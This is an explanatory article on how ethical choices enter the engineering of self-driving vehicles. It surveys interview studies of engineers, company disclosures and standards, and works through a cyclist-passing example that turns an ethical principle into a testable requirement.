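# Ethical questions in self-driving vehicle development and how engineers handle them

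## How a self-driving vehicle works and where ethical choices enter

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or lorry whose system does all the driving under stated conditions, so nobody has to watch the road. Sensors measure the surroundings, software turns the measurements into a path and a speed, and motors work the steering and brakes. The kind most people are likely to meet is the robotaxi, a self-driving car that passengers hail through a phone app.

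Human drivers settle most moral questions on the road without noticing them. A driver who squeezes past a cyclist on a narrow street puts saving a few seconds ahead of a small risk to the cyclist, probably out of habit. A robotaxi's engineers have to decide how close is too close months before the car meets a cyclist, and program or train the software accordingly. Their decision then applies to every car in the fleet. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, ask whether such a car has morals of its own or only those of its creators, and they count managers and sales staff among the people involved in building it.

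### Driver assistance, self-driving and operating conditions

Many cars now on sale can steer and brake by themselves on a motorway, but nearly all of them offer only driver assistance, which means a human remains the driver and must supervise the system the whole time. SAE International, a standards body for the transport industry, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with the help of warnings. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, while the human watches the road. From Level 3 upwards, the system monitors the road. At Level 3 the human must still take over when the system prompts them, whereas a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop if nobody takes over. A Level 5 system would do all of this on any road in any weather, and no company has achieved it.

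A vehicle's automation level depends more on the human's job than on the machinery. Tesla's robotaxi service uses the Model Y in both Houston and the San Francisco Bay Area, but Kothari notes in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that drivers supervise the Bay Area cars because of California's rules. The Houston cars do not depend on anyone in the front seat paying attention, but a lapse by a Bay Area driver could be fatal.

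Every system below Level 5 has operating conditions, or an "operational design domain": the roads, speeds, weather and times for which its engineers designed it. These conditions can be very narrow. Until January 2026, Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 system that worked only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 64 km/h. When engineers include a kind of road, they judge that the vehicle can handle what happens there, and the people already using that road have to bear the consequences of that judgement.

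Regulators sometimes overrule a company's decision about where its driverless cars can operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from the state's freeways, effective 11 November 2026. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that a driver had filmed another trying to pass police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The order covered only California, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market. The company still plans to test on highways with a trained specialist in the car. A road can therefore be outside a driverless car's operating conditions but still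 open to a test car with someone ready to take over.

In late 2026, driverless service is still limited to particular cities. Operators have nearly 6,000 robotaxis in 14 American cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese ones, according to DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (2026), a market analysis from Taiwan. Malinga (2026), in *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*, cites a different firm's estimate of 6,500 worldwide at the end of 2025, so the fleet has roughly doubled in a year if the two counts are comparable. Malinga also identifies the Middle East as a third centre and notes recent launches in Europe, South Korea and Singapore. By June, Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week with 3,500 cars, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas according to Potter, but 13 according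 to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Tesla serves eight cities in Texas and Florida. Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the Chinese company Baidu, runs without drivers in Shenzhen and Dubai and is testing in London, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

### Coming up behind a cyclist

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h along a two-way street, in a country where traffic keeps right. A cyclist is riding 30 metres ahead at 18 km/h, and the car will draw level in about five seconds. In that time its software will measure the surroundings, work out the possible actions, pick one and carry it out, repeating this cycle many times. Developers commonly divide the work into four stages, called perception, prediction, planning and control.

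Perception software detects and classifies what is around the vehicle, using cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. For a cyclist, it outputs a position, a speed and a label with a confidence score, such as "cyclist, 0.7". Someone has to choose the score at which the car must respond. If the threshold is low, the car will brake for shadows and plastic bags, and the driver behind may run into it. If it is high, the car will sometimes fail to respond to a person. Better sensors and training reduce both errors, but for any given system, moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other, which often makes some people safer while putting others at greater risk.

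Sensors also give conflicting readings. Holstein and colleagues imagine a car in heavy weather whose navigation data show a street ahead and whose radar detects nothing in the way, while its camera detects an obstacle. Engineers must decide beforehand how far to trust each source. Adding more data does not solve this problem, because more data needs more filtering, and a filter strict enough to remove every false echo may also remove the signal from a real cyclist.

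The prediction software estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Because there is a pothole in the road, it might give a 90% chance that the cyclist rides straight on, 9% that they swing out around the hole, and 1% that they turn left across the car's path. Engineers have to decide how unlikely a movement must be before the car may ignore it. If they set the cut-off at 2%, the car will ignore the possible left turn, even though a fleet that passes thousands of cyclists a day will often meet one-in-a-hundred events. But a car with no cut-off will hang back from nearly everyone, since almost any pedestrian or cyclist might do something odd.

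The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. In a common design, it generates many candidate trajectories, each a path with the speeds along it, and gives each one a penalty score. Coming near other people, delay, hard braking and crossing a line on the road all raise the score. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest score.

Suppose the lane is 3.3 metres wide, the cyclist's outer elbow is 1.1 metres from the kerb, and the car is 2 metres wide. If the car stays in its lane, it passes the cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare, which is frightening and dangerous. To leave a gap of 1.5 metres, it needs 4.6 metres of road, so it must cross the centre line by 1.3 metres, into the path of any oncoming traffic. It can also wait behind the cyclist, which delays its passenger and the drivers behind. People set the penalties that determine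 which option the software selects, either directly or by choosing which recordings of human driving it learns them from.

Control turns the chosen trajectory into movements of the steering, motor and brakes. The car never follows that trajectory exactly, because wind or a wet surface can push it several centimetres off its path. A planned gap of 1.5 metres may shrink to 1.4, so engineers have to decide how much error to allow for. They also decide how hard the car may brake if the cyclist swerves. Full braking gives the cyclist the best chance of avoiding injury, but it can hurt a passenger without a seat belt and leaves the driver behind less time to react.

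Some developers now train a single large network to handle most of the steps from sensor data to driving, an approach known as "end-to-end". Malinga reports that, according to the research firm Berg Insight, such models could reduce the engineering work each new city requires. An end-to-end system may have no line of code that sets the gap at 1.5 metres. The gap results from the driving examples in the training data and from how the developers scored the network's attempts. People have still chosen the gap, in a sense, but it is harder to find where they did so.

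Mistakes in any of these choices can also last longer than a human driver's. A driver who frightens a cyclist can drive more carefully the same day, but Holstein and colleagues point out that a car's software may have to wait for an update. They add that the software can miss something new, such as an unusual road sign, that a human would understand from context.

### Risk, and why it is never zero

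To compare options like these, engineers use the notion of risk: the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it.

risk = probability × harm

The figures in this example are invented, except for the number of rides. Suppose that a certain way of passing cyclists leads to a collision once in 10 million passes, and that the expected harm of a collision is 0.2 on a scale where 1 is one death, roughly a serious injury. The expected harm of one pass is then 0.0000001 × 0.2, or 0.00000002, too small for any individual driver to notice. But Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, according to Axios, or 26 million a year. With one such pass on every ride, the expected harm is 26 million × 0.00000002 = 0.52 a year, equivalent to about one death every two years. Suppose the engineers could avoid that harm by making each car wait ten seconds longer for a wider gap. Passengers would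 then lose about 72,000 hours a year in total. Development teams do face choices of this form, which a driver alone in a car never sees laid out this way.

Multiplying probability by severity gives the same risk for a collision that is five times rarer but always fatal, and whether the two are equally bad is a moral question. The product also doesn't show who bears the risk, which is why the risk formulas used in planners are disputed.

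A self-driving car cannot avoid imposing some risk on people. At 40 km/h, a car that needs half a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road (at 7 metres per second squared) travels about 14 metres before it stops. If someone closer than that steps off the pavement into its path, it cannot stop in time. To stop within two metres, the car would have to pass every pedestrian at about 10 km/h, and it would still depend on sensors that sometimes fail. Very slow cars are also dangerous because other drivers swerve around them. Stopping is not always safe either. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck at railway crossings and stopped at junctions during a power cut.

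A vehicle allowed to create no risk would therefore never drive. Many of its passengers would instead travel in cars driven by people, which also carries risk. Engineers can choose how much risk the vehicle creates, who bears it and what people get in return.

### The trolley problem

Public discussion of self-driving cars has mostly been about the trolley problem, a family of cases that ask whether one must let several people die or cause the death of one. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five people are working on the first track and one on the second, and the tram will kill whoever is on the track it takes. Later philosophers produced many variants.

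In Holstein and colleagues' version for cars, a group of people suddenly blocks the street in front of a self-driving car that is going too fast to stop. The car can hit the group, or it can swerve onto the pavement and kill an uninvolved pedestrian. In one variant, a concrete wall replaces the pedestrian, so swerving kills the car's passenger. Other variants change who the people are, making the lone pedestrian a child, a relative, or a dictator who has killed thousands.

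This problem became the best-known part of the subject because it is quick to explain, needs no engineering, and gets different answers from different people. Moral theories disagree about it too. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, would minimise the number of deaths even if that meant killing the passenger, while someone who believes that some duties may not be broken for the sake of a better total might refuse to steer at the bystander. Self-driving cars also seemed to turn an old classroom puzzle into a practical one. A human driver in that position reacts in a fraction of a second, and we hardly call it a decision, whereas a programmer would be choosing in advance. The variant with the wall raised the further question of whether customers would ride in a car that might sacrifice them. By 2018 Holstein and colleagues could cite discussions of the problem in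 *Science*, *Scientific American* and several computing and engineering journals. They call it "grossly misleading" as a picture of the engineers' task, though other writers disagree.

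## What engineers say about the ethics of their work

The people who build self-driving vehicles disagree about the trolley problem too. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) interviewed 24 experts in Switzerland for *Bearing the weight*, and 15 of them brought up such collision dilemmas. Nine saw these as a major challenge, while the other six thought they would happen too rarely to deserve serious attention.

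The researchers, from an institute for biomedical ethics in Basel, interviewed each expert for about an hour between March 2022 and February 2023. They asked the experts to defend their opinions as well as state them. Nine of the 24 had programmed decision-making software for self-driving vehicles or developed other parts of them. Eight were programmers in automation and control, nearly all with experience of transport systems. The rest included professors, people who ran trials on public roads, and senior staff at companies and regulators. The paper doesn't split its counts by job, so readers can't tell whether the nine who had worked on the vehicles answered differently from the others.

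The counts show only who mentioned a subject, so an expert who never brought up collisions may still have worried about them. The wording of one question may also have raised the number who did bring them up. The interviewers began with general questions to avoid leading anyone, but they asked where the main "ethical/moral dilemmas" would arise, and the word "dilemma" could easily bring the trolley problem to mind.

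Engineers do raise such cases when no ethicist is present, though. Fierce Electronics (2024) reports that designers and engineers on an industry conference panel asked what a car should do if a six-year-old girl and an 80-year-old walked into the road from opposite sides, too late for it to brake. Later research has examined what experts would want the car to do. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) examines why experts change or keep their opinions when they consider such crashes. According to *'That's just weird'* (2025), another interview study, some experts prefer that the vehicle make life-and-death decisions, but experts have no common view.

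### Whom researchers have reached

Interview studies reach few of the people who build robotaxis, because the companies compete hard and an outsider can't simply ask to speak to their programmers. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), a study of whether self-driving companies would share data about crashes, researchers found company insiders through professional contacts. This method is sensible, but it favours engineers who already know academics and are willing to talk to them.

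Many of the experts in this research are academics. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 of them from universities. Three of the six from industry were consultants, and only one gave their role as engineer. Academics who study self-driving vehicles know a lot about them, but they don't have release dates to meet or managers pressing them to stop the car from braking for harmless objects.

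The samples also poorly reflect where self-driving vehicles are now on the road, since most robotaxis run in the United States and China. Milford and colleagues concede that both countries invest far more in the technology than Switzerland does, although many of their interviewees had connections abroad. Suryana and colleagues interviewed people in the Netherlands, Britain, the United States and Israel. A larger survey, *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), drew usable answers from 90 experts in 29 countries. Most lived in Europe or China, and only one lived in the United States. Participants usually stay anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any of them work for Waymo or Baidu.

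### Concerns other than crashes

Every expert in the Swiss interviews named at least one ethical concern. One expert first asked where the ethical issue was with an iPhone, but then conceded that a world with only self-driving cars might give someone a monopoly on transport. The same expert said that the cars' carbon emissions would kill more people than their crashes.

Six of the 24 raised responsibility for accidents. Four worried that many people would not be able to afford the vehicles, and four expected more traffic. One explained that passengers who can work on the way will put up with longer commutes, so people will move further out. Three worried about the data that companies use to train the software, citing bias and the privacy of people the cars film. One of them objected that Tesla sends its footage to the United States.

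A programmer can do little about several of these problems. Adding a penalty to a planner will not make rides cheaper or stop people moving to the suburbs, because those outcomes depend on company managers and governments. But the programmer's own work also raises ethical questions in ordinary driving, and Suryana and colleagues asked about these. They started from the theory of "meaningful human control", which holds that an automated system should respond to people's reasons for acting. So they asked their 18 specialists what a vehicle should take into account when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, traffic law, fairness, comfort, efficiency and local custom.

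The specialists then watched a video of a car coming up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The other lane is empty for the moment, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and the car's passenger has an important meeting to get to. Only one specialist, an expert on the law, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should cross the lines and overtake, because staying behind makes the cyclist nervous, irritates the passenger and holds up traffic, which may create new risks.

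The researchers asked what would happen next, and only some of the specialists went on to say what ought to happen, so the 17-to-one split was not a vote on the right action. Some also assumed that a human driver could take over, which is true of driver assistance but not of a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Still, the answers show that "safety first" does little to settle what a car should do. The specialists treated safety as non-negotiable, but some used it as a reason to stay back and others as a reason to overtake. One remarked that a car aiming for zero risk might never move.

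Some specialists also raised fairness. One said that pedestrians deserve the same consideration as people inside a car, and another said that safety features should not be reserved for buyers of expensive models. But five of the six people the paper cites on fairness were academics, and the sixth, a safety consultant, spoke about a duty to avoid harming people and animals. With so few participants, this pattern may be chance, but it fits what companies have written.

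### What companies publish

In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) collected 86 business and technical documents from 29 of the 66 companies with permits to test self-driving vehicles in California in June 2020. They read the documents and then used software to count keywords, looking for 21 ethical issues taken from published guidelines on AI. They also reviewed 238 academic papers on the ethics of self-driving vehicles.

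More companies wrote about safety and cybersecurity than about anything else. The common good and sustainability came next, followed by human oversight of the vehicles. None of the documents addressed fairness or discrimination. More than half of the academic papers mentioned the trolley problem, but no company document described such a case.

Nuro, a company that makes small delivery vehicles, wrote that if a collision were unavoidable, its vehicle could put the safety of people outside ahead of its own contents. Martinho and colleagues suspect that Nuro could be more open than other companies because its vehicles carry goods rather than passengers. To be as open, a company that sells rides would have to tell its customers whether the car might sacrifice them.

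Despite this silence, some companies acknowledged the risk of crashes. Toyota wrote that no automated system was likely to prevent them entirely, and several companies described simulating rare and dangerous situations. Toyota and Intel also wrote of vehicles that would never be to blame for a crash. This goal is more modest than preventing all injuries, since a car can injure someone without being at fault.

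Companies write these documents for investors, customers and regulators, and the tone is overwhelmingly positive. Safety suits these readers because a company can show them a technical solution, such as a better radar, while a finished answer on fairness is harder to present. An engineer at one of the 29 companies may well have checked whether the software detects some pedestrians less reliably than others, but that check might not appear in a sustainability report. The researchers also excluded blog posts and other web pages because they might disappear later, and 37 permit holders contributed nothing.

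The study is now mainly of historical interest. In June 2020, two companies had permission to test in California without a driver, and none had permission to deploy. Companies that now carry paying passengers have more to explain, including which neighbourhoods they serve and what their cars do around an ambulance.

### How much responsibility engineers accept

When Milford and colleagues asked who bears moral responsibility for programming vehicles for collisions, nine of the 24 experts named the manufacturer. Four said programmers could not be held personally responsible. One of them brought up the atomic bomb, asked how far down the blame should go, and thought it wrong to blame a 23-year-old fresh from university. The same expert had less sympathy for a young programmer whose shortcuts endanger the whole system, but added that fear of dismissal may keep junior staff from reporting what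 they notice.

Twelve experts accepted that they, or programmers and designers like them, would bear some of the responsibility. One said they would blame themselves for not having thought of the situation beforehand. Another compared the work to designing anti-lock brakes, where engineers also have a duty to make the product as safe as is reasonable. Five said they had no responsibility for how the vehicles behave, but some of them did not work on the software that chooses a vehicle's path.

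The experts also worried about the law. One asked what would happen to them personally after a collision. Another pointed out that a European driver who kills someone can face criminal charges, and couldn't see who would be charged if a car controlled by a programmer's software killed someone.

An engineer can blame the company and still accept a share of the blame. A manufacturer can be responsible for putting a car on the road while a programmer is responsible for careless work on it. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has done a reasonable job, a difficulty ethicists call the problem of many hands. Suppose one engineer sets the score at which the car responds to a possible cyclist, a second decides which unlikely movements the car may ignore, and a third sets the penalty for passing close. Each setting might be defensible by itself, but the combination might still injure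 someone.

Engineers may also be dealing with ethical questions under other names. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI, including a large vehicle maker. All six said that considering ethics was useful to their organisation but that their development practices did not take it into account. Yet the vehicle maker's head of AI development described checking the models, building backup systems and accepting a small chance of harm, aiming for a system that does less harm than people do in the same situation. This approach involves an ethical judgement about how much risk a company may impose on the public. Another interviewee, who made software for factories, avoided the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently. Engineers who regularly work on ethical questions may therefore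 say no when a researcher asks whether they deal with ethics.

Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, sent a survey to 40 self-driving companies. The nine responses they received suggested that ethics comes up mostly in the later phases of development. By then a team has usually chosen its sensors and the roads it wants to drive on, and changing either is expensive.

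### Designers and engineers

People on the same project can also want different things from the vehicle. For their Swedish bachelor's thesis, *Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers to develop trustworthy AI*, Larsson and Jönelid (2023) interviewed three designers, who study how people use a system, and three engineers, who work on the technology itself. Both groups considered safety highly important, but they differed over what a car should tell its users and what makes it reliable.

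One engineer said that the vehicle needs certification and that the user does not need to know how it works. Another found the warning sounds in today's cars annoying and, as a passenger, wanted no information at all. The designers thought that people would not trust a car they didn't understand, and one resented not knowing what data their own car was collecting. The engineers and designers were partly talking about different things, since a passenger might reasonably want to know where the video goes without wanting to be told about every lane change. Like the engineers, the developers whom Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed, most of them outside the car industry, thought that technical details would do little for users.

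The engineers were ready to trust a car's reliability once it had passed the relevant tests. The designers wanted to see it used widely first, and one suggested about a year on the road. The designers' standard leaves the early risk to the people who ride in the car or cycle next to it in the meantime, even though it sounds more cautious.

Six interviews averaging 28 minutes cannot show that designers and engineers differ in general. Most of the participants were academics, and the two students decided who belonged in which group. One person they classed as a designer specialised in digital services for rural areas, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect how well participants knew cars.

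### Who should set the rules

Few of the Swiss experts wanted to rely on their own moral views. Eight said their views would be unsuitable for programming a vehicle's behaviour in collisions, two thought they would be suitable, and four were unsure. The paper gives no answer for the other ten. Only one of the 24 based their moral outlook on formal study and deliberate reflection, while 11 traced their sense of right and wrong to their upbringing, often to parents or religion. Some worried about bias, and one described themselves as too ambitious and too fond of risk to be a good model for a car.

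One programmer said they would refuse to code a trolley-like case unless the right thing to do was clear. The refusal is understandable, but without special instructions the planner would still pick the trajectory with the lowest penalty, based on penalties that engineers had chosen with ordinary traffic in mind.

Seventeen experts wanted an ethical framework from outside, and 13 thought that programmers would find one helpful. Some hoped it would lead to better decisions, because a single programmer sees only part of the problem. Others wanted relief from blame, which a framework could offer without making the car any safer. One said that a scientist who learned that their algorithm had killed people would feel bad, and would be glad to have followed a guideline.

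The experts may also have asked for guidance partly because their interviewers were ethicists. After discussing hard cases with them for much of an hour, the experts may have felt it would be a little rude to say that ethics was no use. Elger (2025), one of the three researchers, describes interview data in *Interviews on AV ethics with Swiss and international experts* and lists among the project's hypotheses that exchange between disciplines leads to safer design choices. Milford and colleagues themselves recommend guidance and compulsory ethics training.

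By contrast, both groups interviewed for the Swedish thesis, six people in all, thought that enough frameworks and laws already existed, and that the problem was that project teams ignored them or didn't fully understand them. They wanted universities or employers to teach the existing ones. Both findings can be right, because the Swiss question was about collisions, for which Milford and colleagues could find no international technical standard on ethics, while the Swedish interviews covered trustworthy AI in general.

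Clear rules may even lead engineers to think less about ethics. A developer of medical software told Vakkuri and colleagues that strict regulation had already settled most ethical questions, so the company thought about them less. Relying on rules in this way is fine while they cover everything that matters, but it becomes dangerous when a vehicle meets a situation that the rule-makers did not foresee.

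Fourteen of the Swiss experts wanted a framework to be written by a mix of people, typically from industry, government and universities, and sometimes members of the public. Eight mentioned ethicists or philosophers. The one expert who had studied ethics observed that countries do not ask engineers to write ethical rules. Engineers would still have to be involved, if only to explain what the sensors can detect and how quickly the car can stop.

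The experts disagreed about whether the result should be a law or an industry standard. Six favoured government regulation, six favoured combining regulation with an industry standard, and others favoured an industry standard. One supporter of a law doubted that companies would follow anything weaker. Another expert expected today's decisions to be obsolete in five or ten years and said a new law would take too long to get through parliament and the cantons. This expert preferred directives, which officials can revise faster.

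A third expert disliked both legislation and self-regulation, saying that companies would use a law to attack their competitors, while industries that regulate themselves tend to do it weakly. Whoever wrote the guidelines should keep them short and avoid exceptions, which make the work much harder. Programmers would probably welcome that, but a rule such as "Never cross a solid line" would keep the car behind the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines for as long as the lines lasted, which several of the specialists in that study thought was wrong.

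## Turning ethical principles into requirements that can be tested

A planner can follow the rule "Never cross a solid line" because software can check where the line is. Most ethical guidance is less specific. One example is "protect vulnerable road users", meaning people such as pedestrians and cyclists who have no vehicle body around them. A programmer who reads this will probably agree with it but not know what to change in the code. The team first has to turn the principle into a requirement, which is a statement about the vehicle's behaviour that a test can show to be true or false.

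### The guidance and who has to follow it

In 2016 Germany's transport ministry, then called BMVI, appointed a 14-member commission to write ethical rules for automated driving. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, the president of the national automobile club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. It published 20 rules in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Under rule 2, authorities should license a system only if it is expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Under rule 5, vehicles should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Other rules cover hacking, personal data, unavoidable collisions, and making clear at all times whether a person or the system is in control.

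The commission knew that nobody could program a car from these rules. Rule 12 therefore calls for practical programming guidance and for an independent body to review it publicly, but the commission did not name anyone to write it.

The code had no legal force, but it influenced the law. Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted a plan to implement the commission's results. In 2021 the government proposed a law on driverless vehicles (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, 2021), which parliament passed that year. In the bill's explanatory notes, the government wrote that it was taking up the commission's findings, and it cited rule 7, on the priority of human life. But the passage that draws on the code concerns unavoidable collisions. The bill's list of technical requirements has no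 counterpart to rule 5 and mentions neither pedestrians nor cyclists.

The detailed regulations of 2022 set numerical requirements. In tests, a vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses its path at up to 7 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 25 km/h, across the system's whole speed range. A manufacturer that wants to use other values must justify and document them. A company must meet these requirements to get a permit. Officials adapted them from a United Nations regulation on automatic emergency braking, not from the ethics code.

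German manufacturers must also assess their vehicle's risks, show the authorities how they did so, and formally declare that the vehicle meets the law's technical conditions. For conditions that officials could not yet check, the German government planned to accept the declaration alone for a transitional period.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) contains 20 non-binding recommendations that 14 independent experts wrote for the European Commission, addressed separately to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers. They overlap substantially with the German code but are stricter about who benefits. Under recommendation 1, no category of road user should face more risk from self-driving vehicles than from conventional driving, and this applies to each new model and software update. As an invented example, suppose human drivers in a city injure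 100 people a year, including 10 cyclists, and self-driving cars making the same trips would injure 80, including 12 cyclists. The cars could satisfy rule 2 of the German code because total injuries would fall, but they would fail the European recommendation because cyclists would be worse off.

Recommendation 5 uses cyclists as an example. If cyclists suffer more deaths than their share of time on the road would predict, and cars are involved in many of those deaths, governments might require manufacturers to show how their vehicles reduce the disparity. A vehicle could slow down near cyclists or give them more space, even if this leaves other road users less space, provided the total harm to those other users does not rise. The experts did not specify how many centimetres of extra space a vehicle should give.

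The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 39003, its guidance on ethics in the safety of self-driving vehicles, in July 2023. The guidance, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), describes aspects of a vehicle's behaviour that designers should consider. It sets no requirements for the outcome of an ethical decision and offers no method for reaching one, so it contains no test that a vehicle could fail. Companies can choose to certify themselves against what ISO calls "protocol guidelines". The guidance applies only to Level 5 vehicles, which do not exist yet, so strictly speaking it does not cover any robotaxi now in service.

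IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from a large professional body for electrical and electronic engineers, offers a method for turning values into requirements. A team finds out what matters to the people affected by a product, ranks those values, derives requirements from them, and records which value each requirement came from. The team itself decides which values to use. The standard is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

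Engineers' codes of conduct apply to people rather than vehicles. Whitmore, Samaras and colleagues (2022), in *Engineers' Roles and Responsibilities in Automated Vehicle Ethics*, compared the codes of five engineering and computing bodies and reduced the most widely relevant clauses to five activities: considering, identifying, quantifying, mitigating and communicating risks to the public. A professional society can discipline or expel a member who breaks its code, but a programmer can generally work on a robotaxi without joining one. Most codes also require engineers to put public safety first. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, consider this duty important but unclear in how it applies to a particular case, especially when professionals disagree or have little precedent. For example, two conscientious engineers who accept the duty could still disagree about whether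 1.2 metres is enough room for a cyclist.

### Passing a cyclist, from principle to test

To settle that argument, a team can use the example of the robotaxi that comes up behind a cyclist at 40 km/h. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real team would need evidence for each one.

The team begins by listing everyone the manoeuvre affects, including the cyclist, the passenger, the drivers waiting behind and anyone coming the other way. The cyclist could be a child, a courier on a wide cargo bike or a parent towing a trailer. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest extra caution around people whose movements are harder to predict, such as young children, if the car can reliably detect them. The team should also talk to some cyclists. Passengers can complain through the app, but the company may never hear from the cyclists its cars frighten, because they aren't customers.

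Next, the team states the value it wants to protect, in a sentence that could settle a dispute, such as "Saving the passenger time does not justify hitting a cyclist, or frightening one into a fall." The second half is needed because, if only collisions counted as harm, a car could pass 20 centimetres from a cyclist without violating the principle.

The team then looks for hazards, or ways the manoeuvre could hurt someone. The cyclist may swerve around a pothole. The car may misjudge the cyclist's position or drift off its planned path. It may swing out to give the cyclist room and move into the path of a van, or it may never detect the cyclist. Each hazard needs its own requirement, because a car can handle one well and another badly.

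For the swerve, suppose video of local streets shows that cyclists rarely move more than 0.8 metres sideways while a car is passing. The team adds 0.7 metres so that a swerving cyclist still has some space, which makes 1.5 metres. German traffic law also sets 1.5 metres as the minimum in towns. The requirement might then read:

> When the vehicle overtakes a cyclist at up to 40 km/h, it shall leave a gap of at least 1.5 metres in at least 999 of every 1,000 passes. The gap is measured from the widest part of the vehicle, including mirrors and sensors, to the nearest part of the cyclist, bicycle, trailer or load. If the vehicle cannot leave this gap, it shall stay behind.

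A planner that aims for exactly 1.5 metres would break this rule about half the time, since small errors go in both directions. Suppose the error in measuring the cyclist's position has a standard deviation (a typical size) of 8 centimetres, and the error in following the planned path has one of 6 centimetres. If the two errors are independent, they combine as follows:

combined error = √(8² + 6²) = 10 centimetres

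If the errors follow a bell curve, they exceed 3.1 standard deviations in the dangerous direction about once in 1,000 passes. The planner therefore needs a margin of 31 centimetres and should aim for 1.81 metres. On the street described earlier, the car would have to cross the centre line by about 1.6 metres instead of 1.3.

This protects the cyclist by putting the car further into the path of oncoming traffic, so the team needs a second requirement for how much clear road the car must see before pulling out. To start 10 metres behind the bicycle and finish 10 metres ahead of it, the car must gain about 26 metres, counting the length of both. At 22 km/h faster than the cyclist, this takes 4.3 seconds. In that time the robotaxi and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover about 47 metres. If the team also wants three seconds to spare at the end, the margin that German regulations set for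 turning across oncoming traffic, that adds 67 metres. The car must therefore not pull out unless it can see about 160 metres of clear road.

If a self-driving car's sensors can reliably detect an oncoming car at only 120 metres, and passing a cyclist with the required gap needs a longer view of the road, the car has to wait behind the cyclist or the company has to buy better sensors. An ethical principle about cyclists therefore becomes a hardware requirement, and a team that discovers this after ordering the sensors will be tempted to reduce the gap instead.

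The test needs enough passes to check the required failure rate. If the car passed too closely once in 1,000 times, the chance of seeing no close pass in *n* attempts would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 attempts. So 3,000 passes in a row without a failure would give the team 95% confidence that the car meets a target of less than one close pass in 1,000. If one pass fails, the team needs about 4,700 passes in total. The team should set these numbers before testing starts, because otherwise someone may find a reason not to count a failed pass.

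Driving 3,000 passes of a dummy cyclist on a test track takes 150 hours at 20 passes an hour, and that covers only one speed and one kind of bicycle in dry weather. A team would probably run most passes in simulation and use the track to check that the simulated gaps match the measured ones. The German regulations also require manufacturers to validate a simulation against real driving before they rely on it. The test plan should include rain, darkness, trailers and sudden swerves, because almost any system will perform well on average passes in dry daylight.

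Even a car that passes the test leaves some risk. A fleet that gives 26 million rides a year and overtakes one cyclist on each would still come closer than 1.5 metres about 26,000 times. On the same bell curve, all but about 540 of these would still leave at least 1.4 metres. But the curve describes small errors by a car that has detected the cyclist. It doesn't cover a car that hasn't, which might pass at 20 centimetres or hit the bicycle from behind.

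Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the team should record who decided, when, for which software version and on what evidence. The record should also include any objections and the events that would reopen the decision, such as a run of complaints from cyclists. The person who signs needs the authority to delay the launch, because a junior engineer without it would only be there to take the blame. Bonnefon and colleagues recommend a shared map of who is obliged to do what, and warn against both impunity and scapegoating. The cyclists have not agreed to the risk, which is a good reason to publish the requirement and let outsiders review it, as the German commission wanted.

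### A tool arranged by development stage

Hladikova and colleagues tried to bring ethics into this kind of work with a free online tool. They started from a published catalogue of 106 methods for ethical AI, removed those that were no longer available and added newer ones. They arranged the methods by stage, from early development and design through training, building and testing to deployment and monitoring, with a final section on fostering ethics in the team. Developers can search the tool in ordinary language and adapt it for their own company, and it has a page for self-driving vehicles. Many of the methods are general ones for software, such as labels that describe a dataset and toolkits that check a model for bias.

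All nine people who answered the researchers' survey found the tool relatable, but three said they would adopt it and three said they would not. Their comments explain some of the reluctance. They found the language still too general and asked for examples, step-by-step instructions and help with defining ethical metrics. They also wanted to know which actions were critical and which were nice to have.

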